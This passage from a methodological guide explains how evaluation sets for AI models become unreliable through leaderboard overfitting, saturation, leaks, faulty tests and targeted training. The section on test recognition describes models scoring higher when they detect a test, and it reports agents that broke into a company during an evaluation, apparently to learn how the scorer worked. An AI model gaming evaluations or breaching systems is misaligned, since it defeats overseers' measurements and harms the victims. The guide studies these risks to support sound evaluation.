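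The Ladder, a remedy for overfitting to a leaderboard, shows a new score only if it beats the best earlier one by a set margin. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 80%, a submission that gets 80.6% leaves the displayed score at 80%. One that gets 81.4% raises it to 81%, and the next has to exceed 82% to raise it again. Because each rise is at least a point, the displayed score can rise at most 100 times, so developers learn little about the hidden answers however often they submit. The worst-case error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root.

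Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, as the standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the best one so far. For the refund shop's models A and B, the margin was 2.3 points, so B's lead of 6 points would appear on the leaderboard and a lead of 2 points would not. When they applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the ranking hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred there, so this trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from their simulated attack, where it kept the error small.

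The guarantee is too weak to help with a small auxiliary set. The error bound is proportional to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n items. With 100 submissions and 400 items, this expression is 0.30, or 30 percentage points, before any constant factor. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a vulnerability that lets entrants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample is small.

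Detailed feedback also weakens the protection. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study benchmarks that score several criteria and let users weight them as they like. A submission can then be the best under one weighting but not another, so many more submissions set a record and reveal something about the hidden items. The researchers attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the benchmark revealed only record averages, the attacker ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. A builder who measures relevant and irrelevant pairs separately can still limit the risk by telling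 developers only the lower of the two pass rates.

#### How much overfitting occurs in practice

The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set while the competition runs, and a private part decides the winners. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little sign of overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, any effect was typically below 1 point of accuracy.

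Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and all five had small or badly split test sets. One had a public set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that entrants can easily overfit the public score, but some of its examples are the competitions with the largest average gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is.

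In a controlled experiment, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 hyperparameter settings, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on test data. Choosing on the test data raised test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, where both rules picked the same setting in nearly half the runs. On MRPC, a small paraphrase-recognition benchmark, it raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points. On every benchmark, the same type of model ranked first under both rules.

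That result depends on everyone tuning in the same way. On MRPC, the two leading models scored 86.2% and 86.0% when tuned on validation data. If the second model's maker alone had tuned on the test set, that model would have scored 87.1% and taken first place. The experiment also covers only one random search at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of developers learning from each other's scores over years. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a more worrying case in the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition. By 2024, developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

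An auxiliary set of 400 pairs is far smaller than the sets behind the reassuring evidence. A buyer who compares five finished models on it once is still fairly safe, because none of the models could adapt to the results, but a developer who consults it after every change doesn't have that protection. If the chosen model does worse on fresh pairs made in the same way, by more than the sampling error, that is a sign the set has stopped working.

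Writing and labelling fresh pairs is the most reliable remedy. It takes less work to split the existing set at random, choose a model on one half, score it on the other, and average over many splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a repeated-split method for systems tuned on the same benchmark used to score them. Splitting helps only if the evaluator can repeat the whole selection process on each half, and it can't correct for a developer who has already looked at all the items.

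### Saturation

A set is saturated when nearly every candidate passes nearly every item. Suppose two models pass 392 and 388 of 400 pairs. Even if the higher-scoring model fails only pairs that the other also fails, their results differ on just four pairs. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of any difference between them.

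In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) checked whether popular robustness tests for language models had stopped working. They collected 101 combinations of training and test data from papers published between 2020 and 2022, and fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets. For 14 combinations with out-of-distribution test data, at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and at most 3 points lower on the out-of-distribution test. They conclude that further work with these combinations is unlikely to reveal much about robustness.

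Challenge sets, designed to expose particular weaknesses, gave mixed results. For several of these sets, the table shows the best score by any model that reached at least 85% on the standard test.

| Challenge set | Best score (%) | Compared with the same model's standard score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, word-overlap rule | 98.9 | 6.8 higher |
| IMDb film reviews, edited versions | 95.7 | 0.3 lower |
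| HANS, rule about complete phrases | 71.2 | 21.1 lower |
| Quoref, who or what a passage refers to | 64.1 | 27.7 lower |
| PAWS-QQP, misleading paraphrases | 50.9 | 42.2 lower |
| ANLI, third round, written to fool models | 49.6 | 42.5 lower |

The 100 copies of BERT differed widely on the word-overlap items in HANS. By 2023 the best model got nearly all of them right, while another part of HANS was still hard. A builder should therefore check each kind of item for saturation.

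These scores come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show which of the sets would still challenge a current model. MedPIC-Bench and CL-bench Life exposed failures in much stronger models in 2026, but developers have since released even stronger ones. Before reusing any published set, a builder should run two or three current models on it.

High scores on a published set may also come from leaked items, and fresh items can help to rule this out. If scores stay high on the fresh items, the models have probably learned what the set tests, and the builder needs harder items. Scores on the harder set can't be compared with the old ones unless someone reruns the earlier models on it. The old set is still useful as a quick check for regressions, such as a new version of a model scoring 90% where the previous version scored 98%.

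### Training towards the set

Training a model on an auxiliary set's items, or on similar ones, can improve the ability the set measures while damaging another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with its set, SpuriVerse. The set contains multiple-choice questions about pictures in which a misleading detail suggests the wrong answer, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather. For each of 124 types of misleading detail, it has one question from an existing benchmark and ten with computer-generated pictures.

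The researchers fine-tuned two open models on some types of shortcut, then tested them on the other types and on ordinary questions from the same source benchmarks.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, new shortcuts (%) | Llama, ordinary questions (%) | Qwen, new shortcuts (%) | Qwen, ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
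| Original pictures with shortcuts | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated pictures nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on types of shortcut it had never seen, so the model did not simply memorise the training items. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by almost 17 points. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common misleading questions are. If s is their share, the fine-tuned model answers more questions correctly overall only if

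s × (80.0 − 41.6) > (1 − s) × (73.4 − 56.8)

which means that s must be above about 30%. The share in the source benchmarks was probably far lower. GPT-4o answered 55,911 of their questions, and human reviewers attributed only 194 of its errors to shortcuts. The lower overall accuracy could still be acceptable if errors on misleading questions were much more costly.

The researchers suggest that the models learned to look at the whole picture, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions came from shortcuts. The models may instead have learned to distrust the obvious answer. Every shortcut in the training questions leads to a wrong answer, so both strategies raise the score. The strategies give different results on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, so an evaluator who tested only misleading questions could not tell which one the models had learned.

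Some loss may be avoidable, since adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced it for both models. Qwen also gained 10 points on new shortcuts from the original pictures, with no measurable loss. Each test had only about 25 original questions, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

The refund shop would face the same problem if a developer trained a model only on edits that change the decision. The model could learn to change its answer after any edit, which would raise its pass rate on relevant pairs and lower it on irrelevant pairs. To catch this, the shop has to keep measuring both pass rates, along with the main score. It should also keep some kinds of edit hidden from the developer. The extra work is mostly writing and labelling the additional pairs.

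### Leaked and faulty items

Test items can leak into a model's training data through a published paper, a copied web page or a log of earlier tests. The model may reproduce the answer without having the ability the item is meant to test. A lower score on new items helps reveal this, but only if evaluators have checked that those items are not simply harder.

For example, a new model might pass 92% of the shop's old pairs and 81% of a fresh batch. An older model, whose training ended before the shop wrote any pairs, passes 74% of both. The fresh pairs are therefore about as hard as the old ones, and the new model's 11-point drop suggests a leak or training towards the old pairs. The shop can fix this by discarding the old scores and using the fresh batch, but it then loses its record of earlier models unless it can run them again.

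Faulty marking can make leaks more misleading. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. As The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

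That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share among the other 362 problems could be much lower, because OpenAI reviewed the problems most likely to be faulty. A flawed test may reject a correct repair that a model wrote itself but can accept the original repair if the model has memorised it, so a higher score on such problems may be a sign of a leak. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The company competes on such benchmarks, but the research organisation Epoch AI also rated this one "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

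How far a leak can change a ranking depends partly on how the leaderboard combines its tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first, assuming a perfect score on each of those tasks. For the median model on MMLU, that number was 16 of 57 subjects (28%) when the leaderboard averaged accuracies, and 44.5 (78%) when it averaged win rates, the share of models that a model matches or beats on each subject. These figures are calculations from published scores, not observations of developers training on benchmark tasks.

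### Models that recognise a test

Private, correct and unused items can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Its pass rate on the set is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of items it recognises as tests, a is its pass rate on those items, and b is its pass rate on the rest. If it recognises half the items and passes 95% of them, but passes only 80% of the others, it scores 87.5%. In real use, where it has no reason to suspect a test, the shop would get 80%. Adding more pairs of the same kind would only measure the 87.5% more precisely.

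A system can focus on the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model treats a test like ordinary work, though the incident does not show how the agents would have behaved without a scorer.

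The sign of this problem is a gap in the model's results between items that look like tests and equally hard items that look like ordinary requests. The shop could look for this gap by writing some pairs with the wording, layout and typing errors of real messages, and comparing the results with those on its tidier pairs. If no gap appears, the model may still have recognised both kinds of item as tests. Staff could check more closely by reviewing a random sample of the model's decisions on real requests, but their time is expensive and using customers' messages raises privacy problems.

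### A maintenance routine

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a test set that nobody ever releases, adding new examples regularly, and reporting when a model's training data end. For the refund shop, a routine along these lines could work as follows:

1. **Keep the pairs private and record every use.** The record should include the model, the date, the end of its training data if known, and what the developer learned from the result. Running a pair through a company's online service gives that company a copy, so the shop should check whether the contract allows it to train on customers' data.
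2. **Write fresh pairs from the same recipe.** The recipe covers the requirement, the kinds of edit, the balance of right answers and the labelling procedure. At Gardner and colleagues' usual pace, 100 new pairs take roughly two to five hours to write, plus the time for labelling. An older model should take both batches, to show whether the new one is equally hard.
3. **Hold back a second set and never choose with it.** The shop runs only the selected model on this set, after the choice, to estimate how well it will do. If a poor result leads the shop to pick another model, the second set has helped to make a choice and the shop needs a new one.
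4. **Decide in advance when to replace the main set.** Reasonable triggers are a clear gap between the two sets, several candidates above 97%, or a known leak.

The second set must be large enough to reveal a problem. With 400 pairs for choosing and 200 held back, and pass rates near 90%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.6 points. The shop would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 7 points. Doubling the second set to 400 pairs helps only a little, lowering that detectable gap to about 6 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points will usually go unnoticed. If a gap that small could make a model unacceptable, the shop should set its pass mark a few points higher.
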